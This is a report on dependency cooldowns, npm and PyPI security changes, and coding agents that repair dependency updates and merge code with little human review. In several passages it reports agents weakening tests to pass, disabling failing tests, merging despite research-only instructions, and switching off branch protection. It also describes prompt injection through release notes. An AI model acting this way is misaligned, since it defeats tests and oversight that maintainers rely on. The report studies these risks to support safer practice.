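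Seven days was the most common delay, used in 64.3 percent of the configurations that set a general one. The linter zizmor may also have influenced this choice, because by default it flags any Dependabot cooldown shorter than seven days. When projects later changed their general delay, they always raised it, from three or four days to seven. Few projects set different delays for major, minor and patch releases, and some of those went back to a single delay. No project gave up cooldowns altogether, although a few temporarily removed the setting when it stopped Dependabot from working.

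Projects that merge updates automatically have the most to gain from a delay, because nobody is likely to stop a bad release before it is merged, but they weren't clearly more likely to adopt one. GitHub's auto-merge had been switched on for at least one Dependabot pull request in 20.0 percent of the projects with a cooldown and 13.4 percent of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The share across all the projects was about 14 percent, the closest thing to a current figure for auto-merge use. This is a minimum because it excludes projects that merge with another tool.

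The study measured how many projects adopted a delay, so it can't show whether the 135 projects encountered fewer malicious releases than the others. Tanaka and colleagues stress that it also doesn't establish seven days or three as the best delay. The adoption rate is out of date as a measure of protection, because the new default covers any Dependabot user who hasn't opted out.

### Updates that get past the delay

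A bot's cooldown covers only the updates that the bot proposes. It would not have helped Postman or Trigger.dev, which were infected without a bot. A one-day minimum age in the package manager probably would have helped, since the malicious releases were about 5 and 16 hours old at the time. Renovate's maintainers recommend setting a delay in both the bot and the package manager.

When a bot updates a single package, the package manager may also bring in new releases of transitive dependencies. For npm, Renovate sets a cutoff date so that npm chooses only releases older than the waiting period. But if the existing lockfile already contains a newer release, npm stops with an error, and Renovate tries again without the cutoff and logs a warning.

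Setting a delay in both Dependabot and pnpm can make updates fail. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes pull requests that failed because pnpm's one-day rule rejected caniuse-lite, a transitive dependency that gets a new version almost every day. Dependabot had presumably checked the age of the package it was updating but not the age of caniuse-lite.

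Cooldowns also protect less against accidental breakage than against malware. Registries remove malicious releases but usually leave broken ones in place, and Renovate applies the delay to each version separately. Suppose datefmt 1.4.3 has a bug and the maintainers publish 1.4.4 a day later to fix it. With a three-day delay, Renovate proposes 1.4.3 on the third day, while the fix is still waiting. If the shop's tests miss the bug, auto-merge merges the update and the shop runs the broken version for a day, just as it would have without the cooldown. The developers of pub, Dart's package manager, have discussed skipping a version if a newer one soon follows, reasoning that a quick second release probably fixes something.

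### What happens if everyone waits?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that waiting works only if other people install new releases first. Those people become "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers", and the cautious projects stay safe because somebody else gets hacked. It argues that if every project waited a week, users would find malicious releases a week later and waiting would give no protection.

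Scanners are the main answer to this, since they examine a release when it is published and don't depend on someone being harmed first. Socket flagged axios in six minutes, which suggests that scanning works for malware that is easy to recognize. It works less well for a carefully hidden backdoor. People discovered the one in XZ Utils only because a system ran more slowly than expected, so someone had to be running it. It is also unlikely that everyone will wait, because many developers will keep installing new versions by hand.

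*On dependency cooldowns* (2025) points out that the attacks Woodruff counted happened when attackers could expect their targets to update quickly. If most targets waited a week, attackers might write malware that stays quiet for eight days, so the past success rate may not last. This is a fair criticism of both samples. But waiting also increases the attacker's risk, because the maintainer has a week to notice a release that nobody on the project made. By the summer of 2026, a Hacker News commenter with the same username as that blog, insanitybit, was defending cooldowns, arguing that they give scanners time and don't depend on up-to-date detection rules.

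The free-rider essay proposes moving the wait to the registry. Every new release would sit in an upload queue before anyone could install it normally, while scanners and volunteers examined it and the registry notified the maintainers. The Linux distribution Debian already does something similar by holding new packages for 2 to 10 days before moving them from its "unstable" to its "testing" collection. A queue would protect people who don't know about cooldowns, and it would reveal a stolen account as soon as a maintainer read the notice. The registry would need staff to handle urgent exceptions, and the essay suggests funding them by charging companies for faster review. A small Ruby registry, gem.coop, offers a 48-hour delay to users who ask for it, but on npm and Python's registry, PyPI, a new release normally becomes installable within seconds.

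### Fixes that shouldn't wait

A delay that keeps out malicious releases also holds back fixes. This matters most for security holes, because a published fix shows attackers where the hole was. A three-day wait hardly matters if attackers need a month to exploit the hole, but it leaves a project exposed for two days if they need only one.

For this reason, Dependabot and Renovate both exempt security updates from the delay. GitHub warns in *Tame Dependabot* that the exemption helps only if a project has switched on Dependabot's security updates. The exemption also covers only releases that the bot can identify as security fixes. If maintainers fix a vulnerability without announcing it and publish the advisory a week later, the bot treats the fix as an ordinary update until then.

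The package manager's own delay can also block an exempted security fix. Dependabot therefore sets the minimum age to zero for pnpm and Yarn when it prepares a security update. npm has added a warning that appears when the delay stops its audit command from installing a fix, and a list of packages exempt from the delay. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts the delay if the package version a project uses has a published security advisory.

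The exemption for security updates gives attackers a possible way in. *On dependency cooldowns* suggests that someone who controls a package could report a vulnerability in an older version so that bots install the malicious new one without waiting. None of the attacks in the two samples worked this way, but the idea is plausible. A team that automatically merges security updates would have the least time to notice. GitHub's advice to review updates before merging makes more sense for security updates than for routine ones, because there is no waiting period to catch what the tests miss.

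### What the registries changed in 2026

npm now blocks install scripts by default. Version 12, released on July 8, 2026, runs a dependency's script only if the project has explicitly allowed it, as GitHub had announced in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). This protects test servers and developers' laptops from the first minute of an attack, when a bot's cooldown may not apply. It would have disarmed the install scripts used against axios and eslint-config-prettier, unless a project had allowed those packages to run them. The malware in chalk would have worked as before, because it ran in the visitor's browser. Attackers can also move their code from the install script into the package itself, where it runs as soon as a test loads the package.

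Other measures make it harder to publish a malicious release. Since May 2026, npm has offered package authors staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication (The Hacker News, *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks*, 2026). An attacker who stole only a publishing token could upload a release but not make it available. npm has also begun to phase out tokens that bypass two-factor authentication (Gooding, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, 2026).

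npm now makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports the arguments this set off. One critic pointed out that a maintainer on holiday could easily miss a three-day window. Another described buying the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars, and said 72 hours would have made no difference there. That critic wanted authors to sign their packages cryptographically, as Linux distributions have done for decades. A third commenter replied that a hijacked build system will sign malware too, and that Linux distributions are safer because few people can publish and releases take time to go out. InfoQ notes that the strongest protections, such as staged publishing, remain optional.

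PyPI no longer allows new files to be added to older releases. *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026) presents this as a defence against "silent wheel poisoning", in which an attacker adds a malicious file to a version that people already trust. A cooldown based on the version's age would miss this attack, because the version is already old enough to pass.

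GitHub also has a package firewall, which Zorz (2026) describes in *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*. Much like Jurković's server, it lets a company block known malware and very new npm releases on every machine it covers. Dependabot can now also send an alert when a project already uses a malicious version. Teams have to turn these alerts on, and so far the alerts cover only npm. GitHub paused an earlier version of the alerts in 2022 because it raised false alarms when a company's private package shared its name with a malicious public one.

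## What changes when a coding agent handles the dependency update?

When an update breaks a project, the bot's pull request keeps failing its checks until a developer reads the release notes, finds the code that relied on the old behaviour and rewrites it. Coding agents can now do that work, and at least one company lets an agent decide which updates to merge.

### The bot proposes and the agent repairs

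Since April 2026, GitHub users have been able to assign Dependabot's security alerts to a coding agent. According to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026), Dependabot proposes the nearest patched version, and an agent takes over if that version breaks the build or the tests. The user chooses Copilot, Claude or Codex, or assigns several agents to the same alert and compares their fixes. Each agent studies the advisory and how the project uses the package, opens a draft pull request, and tries to fix any failing tests. If a package contains malware and no clean newer release exists, the agent can move the project back to the last safe version. GitHub warns that the fixes are "not always correct" and tells users to review them before merging.

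In July, GitLab (2026) began public testing of its system, which starts automatically when a scan finds a vulnerable package. A bot opens a pull request with the fixed version. If CI fails, an agent adds repairs to the same pull request until CI passes, or gives up and posts what it found. The agent uses the error logs, the package's changelog and release notes, and the project's own code, according to GitLab's *Agentic breaking change resolution*. GitLab says the system "never merges on its own".

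Spotify merged automated changes for years before it added an agent. Its scripts update dependencies and make other routine changes across thousands of software components. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* counts more than 2.5 million merged pull requests of this kind, the vast majority merged with no person involved. The scripts handled changes to the code itself poorly, because they ran into many unusual cases across so many components. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) gives its Maven package updater as an example. Spotify now uses scripts for simple changes and Honk, an agent that runs on Claude, for complicated ones.

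In 2026, one of Spotify's automated dependency upgrades passed the company's checks, then failed in production and affected users. Singer's *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* doesn't say whether a script or an agent made the change. Spotify is responding with stronger checks, more capacity to undo changes, and a schedule much like the University of Cambridge's, which keeps automated changes within the responsible team's working hours.

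Most updates don't need an agent. *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?* (Fan, Yin and Chen, 2026) examines 497 update pull requests found by searching GitHub for words such as "fix" or "rollback". The search was meant to find many repairs, but only 72 of the updates had needed real changes to keep the project working. A simple classifier ranked the updates by how likely they were to need repair, using little more than their titles, and placed 37 of those 72 in the top fifth. A team can skip the agent when an update scores low, but the researchers stress that a low score doesn't make the update safe to merge without review.

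A DeepSeek model also judged 60 of the pull requests without opening the code or running any tests. It flagged five of the 12 that had needed repair. An agent that decides which updates are safe therefore probably needs access to the project as well as the bot's description.

### ZenBusiness's overnight merges

ZenBusiness, which helps people set up small companies, gave an agent that access and the right to merge. ZenBusiness' *Toss the Keys & Don't Watch the Catch* describes the system, called the Dependabot Janitor, which runs nightly on about thirty of the company's repositories.

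At ZenBusiness, an ordinary program first collects Dependabot's open pull requests and drops those from repositories that haven't opted in, those with merge conflicts, and those whose version jump is larger than the repository allows. A Claude agent (the company doesn't name the model) then receives the rest, one batch per repository. The company put the program first because nobody can persuade an agent to merge an update it never received.

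The agent first judges whether the checks that run on pull requests would catch a fault in the code the update affects. A rule that merges every update whose checks pass doesn't assess this. In one service, hundreds of tests passed, but none covered the modules the update affected, which were the ones that use the database. The agent left that update for a person. It also leaves an update for a person whenever it can't work out what code the update affects.

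The agent merges patch and minor updates if the tests look good enough and the required checks pass. For a major update, it reads the changelog, checks whether the project uses anything that changed, and writes a recommendation. It is allowed to approve a major update but not to merge it. Its approval could satisfy a project's review requirement, in which case the developer who clicks "merge" may be the only person who has looked at the update.

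ZenBusiness set out to make these limits "structurally impossible to break", and some of them come close. The agent can't push code because it has no tool for changing files. If a repository's limit excludes major updates, the agent never sees them. But some repositories let major updates through so that the agent can investigate them. The agent then has a tool that could merge the update, and the only safeguard is written instructions, given at two separate points, not to do so. ZenBusiness calls such instructions "the weak material". It would be safer for the merge tool's code to check the version jump and reject major updates.

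In its first seven weeks, the Janitor merged about 250 updates and returned more than 800 to people with an explanation. Teams had used those explanations to clear about 245 of them. ZenBusiness also says teams improved their tests because of the refusals.

The 800 include major updates and updates with failing checks, which a simple rule would also have held back. ZenBusiness doesn't give the most useful number, which is how many were patch or minor updates with passing checks that the agent stopped because the tests were weak. Without that number, it's hard to tell how much the agent added to the rule.

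ZenBusiness also admits, "We have no eval measuring whether the Janitor's judgement is good." It accepts this because a wrong refusal only means that somebody has to review the update manually. A wrong merge could do more harm. ZenBusiness mentions none, but 250 merges are too few to show much about how often they happen. If 2 percent of updates break a project, as in the earlier estimate, about five of the 250 would do so. Tests from the best quarter of projects would miss one of these, and average tests two or three. Seven weeks without a bad merge would therefore be unsurprising with tests from the best quarter and quite possible with average ones.

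In one refusal, the agent had misread how a team checked its updates. It looked only at GitHub's own workflow files and missed that the team clicked through a preview copy of its website, which an outside service built for each pull request. When a maintainer pointed this out, the agent acknowledged the mistake but still refused, because the preview shows only that the site can be deployed, not whether it works.

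### How often can agents repair a broken update?

In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the updates that bots can't finish alone. They began with 4,660 merged pull requests that a bot had opened and people had then extended with code or test changes. One of them updated glob, a package that finds files by name pattern. The new version had replaced the call `glob.sync` with `globSync`, so the project's code had to change too.

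Many of these pull requests also contained unrelated work. To be sure that the update caused the failure and that the developer's repair fixed it, the researchers ran each project in four states:

```
old version, original code and tests                → must pass
new version, original code, developer's new tests   → must fail
new version, developer's repair and new tests       → must pass
old version, developer's repair and new tests       → must fail
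```

The last check excluded tasks that an agent could pass without updating anything. After all the checks, 203 tasks remained, in JavaScript, Java, Go, Rust and Python. Each agent received the old project and an instruction to make the update, and had one hour and one attempt. The researchers hid the developer's repair and new tests until the end.

They tried three models in several harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and run it in a loop:

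| Model | Copilot CLI | Codex | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.3% | 48.8% | 39.9% | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | not tested | 38.9% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.1% | not tested | 26.1% | 28.1% |

The best combination of model and harness solved 100 of the 203 tasks, and 65 were not solved by any combination. GPT-5.5 solved 30 more tasks in Copilot CLI than in Claude Code. These rates apply only to updates that had already needed a person, so they don't measure performance on routine patches. Current agents may well do better, since the researchers used newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, to classify the failures but didn't test them on the tasks.

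The most common problem, in 36.5 percent of the 1,262 failed attempts, was an incomplete repair. For example, one project used a package for talking to GitLab that had switched its ID numbers to a larger integer type. Two agents changed the type in one part of the code but left a helper function that converted the numbers back. In 31.5 percent of failures the repaired code ran but behaved wrongly, and in 28.6 percent the agent misdiagnosed the problem. An attempt could fall into several categories, and the shares are approximate because the models that sorted the attempts agreed only moderately.

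Agents consulted documentation less than the usual description of their job suggests. GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI, the best combination, looked at release notes or other documentation for the package in only 18 of 203 attempts. It more often inspected the package's code (151) or ran tests and builds (169). With short instructions to read the migration notes, search for every affected use and check the result, the same combination solved 115 tasks. Codex improved less, from 99 to 105.

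Under auto-merge, a repair that leaves the tests failing will wait for a person, so the dangerous repair is one that is wrong but passes. Luo and colleagues don't count how many failed repairs would have passed the project's existing tests, but one of their cases shows how one could. ArcadeDB, a database, updated a component in which adding one to the largest allowed integer used to return a result and now raises an error. Two agents added code that kept the old behaviour. The project's old test expected that behaviour, so it would probably have passed, and only the developer's new test exposed the mistake.

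A team can't simply forbid agents to edit tests, because many correct repairs need such edits. In 142 of the 203 tasks, the developer had changed existing tests or their supporting data to match the new version. But an agent that is allowed to edit tests can also weaken them to get a pass. The researchers found clear cases of this in 71 of the failed attempts, or about 6 percent.

### Which versions do agents choose?

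Agents also change dependencies while doing other work, such as adding a feature that needs a new package. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) counts 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests by agents and checks each change against the vulnerabilities that were public when the agent opened the pull request.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
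| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependency changes | 53,277 | 63,785 |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 826 | 1,975 |
| Vulnerabilities introduced | 924 | 659 |
| Share of added or updated versions with a known vulnerability | 2.46% | 1.64% |

The agents introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. But the two groups did different tasks. People made nearly ten dependency changes per pull request and agents fewer than two, so a few large clean-ups could account for much of the human total. The agents look better when vulnerabilities are counted per pull request, introducing about 3 per 100 against 10 for people. The share of versions that were vulnerable is the fairer comparison, and by that measure the agents did modestly worse.

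A patched version already existed for 87 percent of the agents' vulnerable choices. A program could have flagged these choices by looking up each version in a public database, without judging the code. The agents' choices were also harder to fix, since 37 percent needed a major update, compared with 13 percent of the human choices.

The pull requests came from Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which uses the same collection, they date from December 2024 to July 2025, several generations of models ago. Researchers' counts of new dependencies in this collection also differ widely. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2026) examined 26,760 of the pull requests and found that only 1.3 percent added dependencies, 2,128 in total. Singla and colleagues' figures imply about 24,000 additions. Singla's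 team covered more languages, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap, so the totals may depend heavily on how each team's software parsed the changes.

In a newer experiment, reported in *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave agents 60 programming tasks that called for a popular package without naming it, and ran each task three times. They counted a version as stale if it ruled out the newest release. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, chose a stale version in 29 percent of the runs where it declared the package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in OpenCode, did so in 39 percent.

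Many of the stale versions were of GitHub Actions components, where every run chose a stale version. The agents wrote tags from memory, such as v4 of a component whose newest release was v7.0.1. Excluding GitHub Actions, the rates of stale versions fall to about 10 percent for Opus and 22 percent for DeepSeek. Neither agent chose a stale version from npm or PyPI, mostly because they used commands that fetch the newest release. The agents chose some of the other old versions deliberately, for example to suit an older version of Java.

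A stale version isn't necessarily vulnerable. For GitHub Actions, the bigger concern is that the agents used a tag at all, since an attacker can move it, as happened with tj-actions.

Sharma and colleagues built YUL to correct these choices as the agent makes them. It checks each dependency against the registry before the agent can save the file, and blocks stale versions and nonexistent packages. The second check matters because agents sometimes invent package names, which an attacker can then register. With YUL, Opus switched to the newest release in 93 percent of the runs where it first chose a stale one, and DeepSeek did so in 96 percent. For GitHub Actions, YUL also replaced the tag with a digest.

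But requiring the newest release defeats a cooldown. During the three hours when axios 1.14.1 was available, YUL would presumably have rejected the previous, clean version and prompted the agent to install the malicious one. A safer check would require the newest release that has passed the team's waiting period and has no known vulnerability.

### An agent alongside a fixed rule

The risk depends mostly on what the agent is allowed to do. For patch and minor updates, ZenBusiness's agent can only hold back changes that a plain auto-merge rule would have merged, so the project is no worse off than under that rule if the agent misjudges the tests. This benefit disappears if teams expect the agent to notice poor testing and therefore turn on auto-merge for poorly tested projects, where they would never have trusted a plain rule.

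A coding agent may also read a package's release notes, which a fixed rule ignores. An attacker who controls the package could use the notes to tell the agent that the release is safe or to give it other instructions, a technique called prompt injection. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers edited a project's setup guide to steer agents towards untrusted registries and vulnerable versions. If an agent can only hold updates back, the attacker gains little from misleading it, because a malicious patch release would pass a fixed rule anyway. An agent that repairs code is more exposed because it can edit files. It may also install the new release to test its work, which puts any keys in its environment at risk before anyone has approved the update.

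Agents can also distrust legitimate information. In 11 of its runs with YUL, DeepSeek suspected that a genuine correction was a prompt injection, in one case because it believed that version 7 of a component didn't exist.

Passing tests are also weaker evidence when an agent repairs the code. When a bot changes only a version number, nobody has tailored the change to pass the team's tests. GitLab's agent keeps editing until CI passes, so it may end up with code that passes the tests but is wrong, as probably would have happened with the ArcadeDB repairs.

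A repaired update also contains new source code, although the bot may still label it a patch. On GitHub, auto-merge stays on when someone with write access adds a commit, so an agent's repair to the bot's branch could merge under a rule the team wrote for version changes. GitHub's agents avoid this by opening a separate draft pull request, which nobody can merge until someone marks it as ready. GitLab's agent adds its repair to the bot's pull request, and the project's approval settings determine whether a person has to read it. Teams can keep such repairs from merging automatically by limiting the auto-merge rule to pull requests that change only dependency lists and lockfiles.

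## How often do coding agents' changes merge with no human review?

Agents also write features, bug fixes and tests. Published figures for how much of this work merges without human review range from 0.24 percent to 79 percent, because researchers have counted different things. Some counted merges by a bot account, some merges by the account that submitted the change, and others pull requests with no recorded review.

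### What GitHub records

GitHub's records don't reliably show whether a person read an agent's code before it was merged. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, reads the new code on a laptop and clicks "merge". If the agent was OpenAI's Codex, the pull request probably came from the developer's own account, so GitHub shows a person merging their own work with no review. If it was GitHub's Copilot, the pull request came from the agent's account, so the same click looks like a person accepting somebody else's work. A workflow that merges once the tests pass may appear as a bot, even though a person wrote the rule. An agent could also merge through the developer's account, and GitHub would then show a person merging the code even though nobody had read it.

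Public data can't fully separate these cases. GitHub shows a project's branch protection rules only to its administrators, so researchers can't check whether the project required a review. Some agent work also carries no label. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) identified 27,842 pull requests as undisclosed agent work that many other studies would have counted as human.

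### Merges by a bot account

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, checked which account merged each pull request. They studied the 29,585 merged or closed pull requests, mostly from April to September 2025, in AIDev, the collection of agent pull requests in which Singla and colleagues counted dependency changes. Bot accounts carried out 54 of the merges, or 0.24 percent, far below the 8.17 percent for Dependabot pull requests up to 2022.

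In 33 of the 54 cases, a person had reviewed the change before the bot merged it. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a project's own auto-merge rule could have triggered those merges. Chung and Hassan therefore treat 21 as the most that agents could have merged on their own authority.

That limit doesn't cover agents working through people's accounts. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how common this became at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji leads a three-person engineering team. From 3 to 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into its main branch, not counting dependency updates. Every change had an approval from an account other than the author's. But when Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions, he found that the only approval for 71 of the merges (27 percent) was one an agent had submitted through his account.

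For some of those approvals, the agent passed on a decision he had made, and for others he let the agent decide, but he kept no record of which were which. A researcher with only GitHub's data would have counted all 71 as approved by a person. We can't tell from one small company how common this is elsewhere, but the example shows that the 0.24 percent figure could be far too low.

### Merges by the submitter

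*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev with 6,618 by people. Among those that were merged, the account that submitted the pull request also merged it in 77.51 percent of agent cases and 57.63 percent of human cases.

The researchers warn about letting the same entity, "especially an AI agent", write and merge a change. But bot accounts made almost none of the merges in this collection, so nearly all of the 77.51 percent must have come through people's accounts. Codex produced about two thirds of the agent pull requests, and its users typically submit them under their own names. In most of these cases, the person who started the agent probably also merged its change.

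Someone else may still have read a self-merged change, since a colleague can approve it and leave the author to merge it. Self-merging was also the usual practice for code that people wrote themselves. Agent users appear to have merged their own submissions more often than other developers did, but the figures don't show how many of those changes went unread.

### No recorded review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61.38 percent of the same 33,596 agent pull requests, merged or not, had no recorded review. Another 23 percent had reviews only from other agents. The researchers counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed, so they missed silent approvals.

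The choice of projects accounts for much of the 61 percent. In projects where the collection also included people's pull requests, 28.92 percent of agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 34.52 percent of people's. In the remaining projects, the agents' share works out to about 74 percent. In projects with pull requests from both, people took part in reviewing about 30 percent of each group's, so a project's habits seem to have mattered more than who wrote the code.

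Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, seem to contradict this. They counted merged pull requests with no comment or review from anyone except bots and the submitter. The share was 79.0 percent for agent pull requests submitted from a person's account, and 19.8 percent for pull requests that people wrote without a declared agent. For pull requests from an agent's own account, it was 1.7 percent (83 of 4,751).

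The gap between 79.0 and 1.7 percent is partly a result of how outside feedback is defined. A person's comments on an agent's work count as outside feedback if the agent submitted the work, but not if that person did. When the agent submits it, even an instruction such as "fix the failing test" counts. Duma and colleagues found that 28 percent of people's review comments on agents' pull requests were instructions of this kind.

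The 19.8 percent for people's own work is also much lower than Duma and colleagues' results suggest. Gao and colleagues added about 175,000 human pull requests, many presumably from busy projects with strict review, and pooled them all. A project with thousands of human pull requests and five from agents therefore strongly affects the human figure but barely affects the agent one. They also counted reviews, not only comments, so an approval without a comment would probably have counted.

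### Did review increase?

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 public projects that had merged or received work from both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12 percent, slightly below the 14 percent for people's pull requests.

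A comment from the person who started the agent was enough to count as review, so this change isn't necessarily a return to normal review. Averaged across projects over the whole period, 34.5 percent of agent pull requests had no human review, and another 40.1 percent had a review only from the person who started the agent. In total, 74.6 percent had no second person in the record, compared with 52.0 percent of people's own pull requests. These two totals are close to the self-merge rates that Yoshioka and colleagues found. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most of the change came from more agent work getting some review, and that review by a second person rose only modestly.

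Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) has newer data but a much smaller sample. Of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and early June 2026, 44.3 percent had no reviewer other than the author or a bot. Amplifying says a low review rate means "the agent self-merges", but the person running the agent could equally have merged the changes.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
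| Chung and Hassan | Merged by a bot account | 0.24% | Not measured |
| Yoshioka and colleagues | Merged by the submitting account | 77.5% | 57.6% |
| Duma and colleagues | No human reviewer, merged or not, in projects with both kinds | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Gao and colleagues | Merged with no outside feedback, submitted from a person's account | 79.0% | 19.8% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged with no human review, February 2026 | About 12% | About 14% |
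| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged with no second person, project average | 74.6% | 52.0% |
| Amplifying | Merged with no reviewer but the author or a bot | 44.3% | Not measured |

The best estimate for public projects is that roughly half to three quarters of merged agent changes show no sign that a second person read the code. Private companies may differ, and several have described their practices.

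### Companies that stopped requiring a human reviewer

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a repository containing the web-hosting company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. A Gemini model labels each change high or low risk. Changes to payments, login, security, data and infrastructure are high risk and need a person's approval. Styling, tests, documentation, restructured code and features that are still switched off are low risk, and an agent approves them. A person must also approve any change to 100 or more files, or to a protected part of the code, even if the model labels it low risk.

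Vercel introduced this gradually. The model first labelled changes for about three weeks without affecting anything, then posted its reasons for engineers to challenge. The company had agreed beforehand to stop the experiment if reverts or rollbacks exceeded three times their usual rate, or if the team came to oppose it.

The model described in the post sorts changes by risk and doesn't look for bugs. Engineers still seem to do much of the merging, since the post says they now merge more in the evenings and at weekends. The agent's role therefore seems more limited than the post's claim that it "reviews and merges" these changes. The model labelled 7 percent of data-integrity changes and 8 percent of security changes as low risk, so those changes could merge without a second reader unless another rule caught them.

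At Intercom, which makes customer-service software, agents approve 19 percent of pull requests without a human reviewer, according to the company's *AI is approving our pull requests*. Separate agents check whether a change matches its description, whether the logic is right and whether it is safe. They refuse to approve large changes. In the first four weeks of wider use, 497 changes written by Claude went into production with only agents reviewing them. The engineer responsible for a change still has to watch it in production and be ready to undo it.

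Anthropic moved in the same direction during 2026. In March, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said the company's review agent would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". By July, the Claude Code team was relying on automated review alone for some changes to the product's "outer layers", team member Cat Wu said in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Named owners still read every change to the core.

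The team removed human review from files where the automated reviewer was catching "100% of the issues", which can only mean the issues somebody knew about. When a change causes an incident, the team adds that change to the reviewer's tests so that future versions should catch similar mistakes. Wu didn't say how many incidents had occurred.

Manji is more open about what went wrong. Before the team enforced its review rule consistently, one agent merged two pull requests although its instructions were to do research and take no action. Other agents temporarily switched off branch protection to merge particular changes, which they could do because his account had administrator rights. Written instructions were a weak control for agents that could disable branch protection, the stronger one.

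### Spotify's scripts and its agent

Spotify's automatic merging began with its maintenance scripts, which it has used more widely since 2021. A script's author decides whether its changes should merge automatically, and each change merges only if the repository's tests pass. Spotify introduced this in stages, based on how critical each component was. Teams can opt out if they give a reason, and they had done so for only about 50 of the thousands of repositories. Another program warns the script's author if too many failed deployments follow automatic merges.

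When Spotify introduced its coding agent, Honk, it kept its existing system for reviewing and merging changes. That system can merge a pull request automatically or leave it for the repository's owners, so Honk's changes did not necessarily merge automatically. In March 2026, Spotify engineers said that Honk's merged pull requests had reached 1,000 every ten days and that reviewing them was the new bottleneck, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026). To speed up review, they were letting the person in charge of a migration approve its pull requests. They mentioned automatic merging only as a possibility for documentation.

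At that rate, Honk would produce about 36,000 merged pull requests a year, so scripts must have produced nearly all of the 2.5 million that Spotify reports. Spotify's long record of automatic merging is therefore evidence about scripts. A script's author could read the code once and know what it would do in every repository, but an agent may write something different in each one.

Early versions of Spotify's agent took shortcuts, such as disabling failing tests or moving a project to an older version of Java. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes a second model that checked each change against the instructions and rejected about a quarter of the sessions, most often because the agent had done more than it was asked. The agent then corrected itself about half the time. Spotify later removed this check because it also blocked valid changes and newer models needed it less.

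Spotify worried most about changes that pass the tests but do the wrong thing. The company warned that reviewers find these hard to spot when an agent changes thousands of components, so human review doesn't solve the problem by itself.

### Do unreviewed changes cause more trouble?

Vercel's data come closest to a direct test of skipping review. Engineers later reverted none of 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of 513 low-risk changes that a person reviewed. At the reviewed group's rate, they would have reverted about 2.6 of the 671, so the difference could easily be chance.

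Engineers also chose which low-risk changes to send for review, and may have picked the ones they were less sure about. The figures don't separate code by agents from code by people, and a revert happens only when somebody notices the problem. The result is good evidence that skipping review of low-risk changes caused no obvious harm, but it provides little evidence about riskier code.

Intercom reports no reverts in a pilot of just over 100 changes that its agents approved, which is too few to rule out a revert rate of 2 or 3 percent. It also found that engineers reverted 0.53 percent of AI-written backend changes and 5.39 percent of those written by people. Those rates compare changes by who wrote them, so they don't show whether skipping human review leads to more reverts. Agents are involved in more than 93 percent of Intercom's pull requests, so the few that people still write alone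 may be unusually difficult.

Academic studies of code after it merges have mostly compared agents with people too. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs, and found slightly fewer such changes among agents' pull requests than among people's. In *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy ran a code scanner before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and concluded that a merge was not a reliable sign of good code. Neither result shows how much a reviewer would have helped. Chung and Hassan list the link between review and later defects as a question for future research.

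A company could test this by sending a random half of its low-risk agent changes to a human reviewer and counting the reverts in each half. The test would need about 6,000 changes in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Vercel's repository gets just over 400 pull requests a week, so even if all of them qualified, the test would take about seven months.

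## Do the update bots' merge rules carry over to code an agent wrote itself?

People who want agents to merge their own work can point to the update bots as a precedent. Step by step, the argument is:

1. For years, teams have let programs merge dependency updates that nobody had read.
2. The harm was tolerable.
3. The changes that coding agents write resemble those updates in the ways that kept the harm tolerable.
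4. So teams may let agents merge their own changes.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, comes close to this when he lists dependency updates with bug fixes, refactoring and small features as changes an agent can sign off. But his main reason for letting agents sign off changes is how capable they have become.

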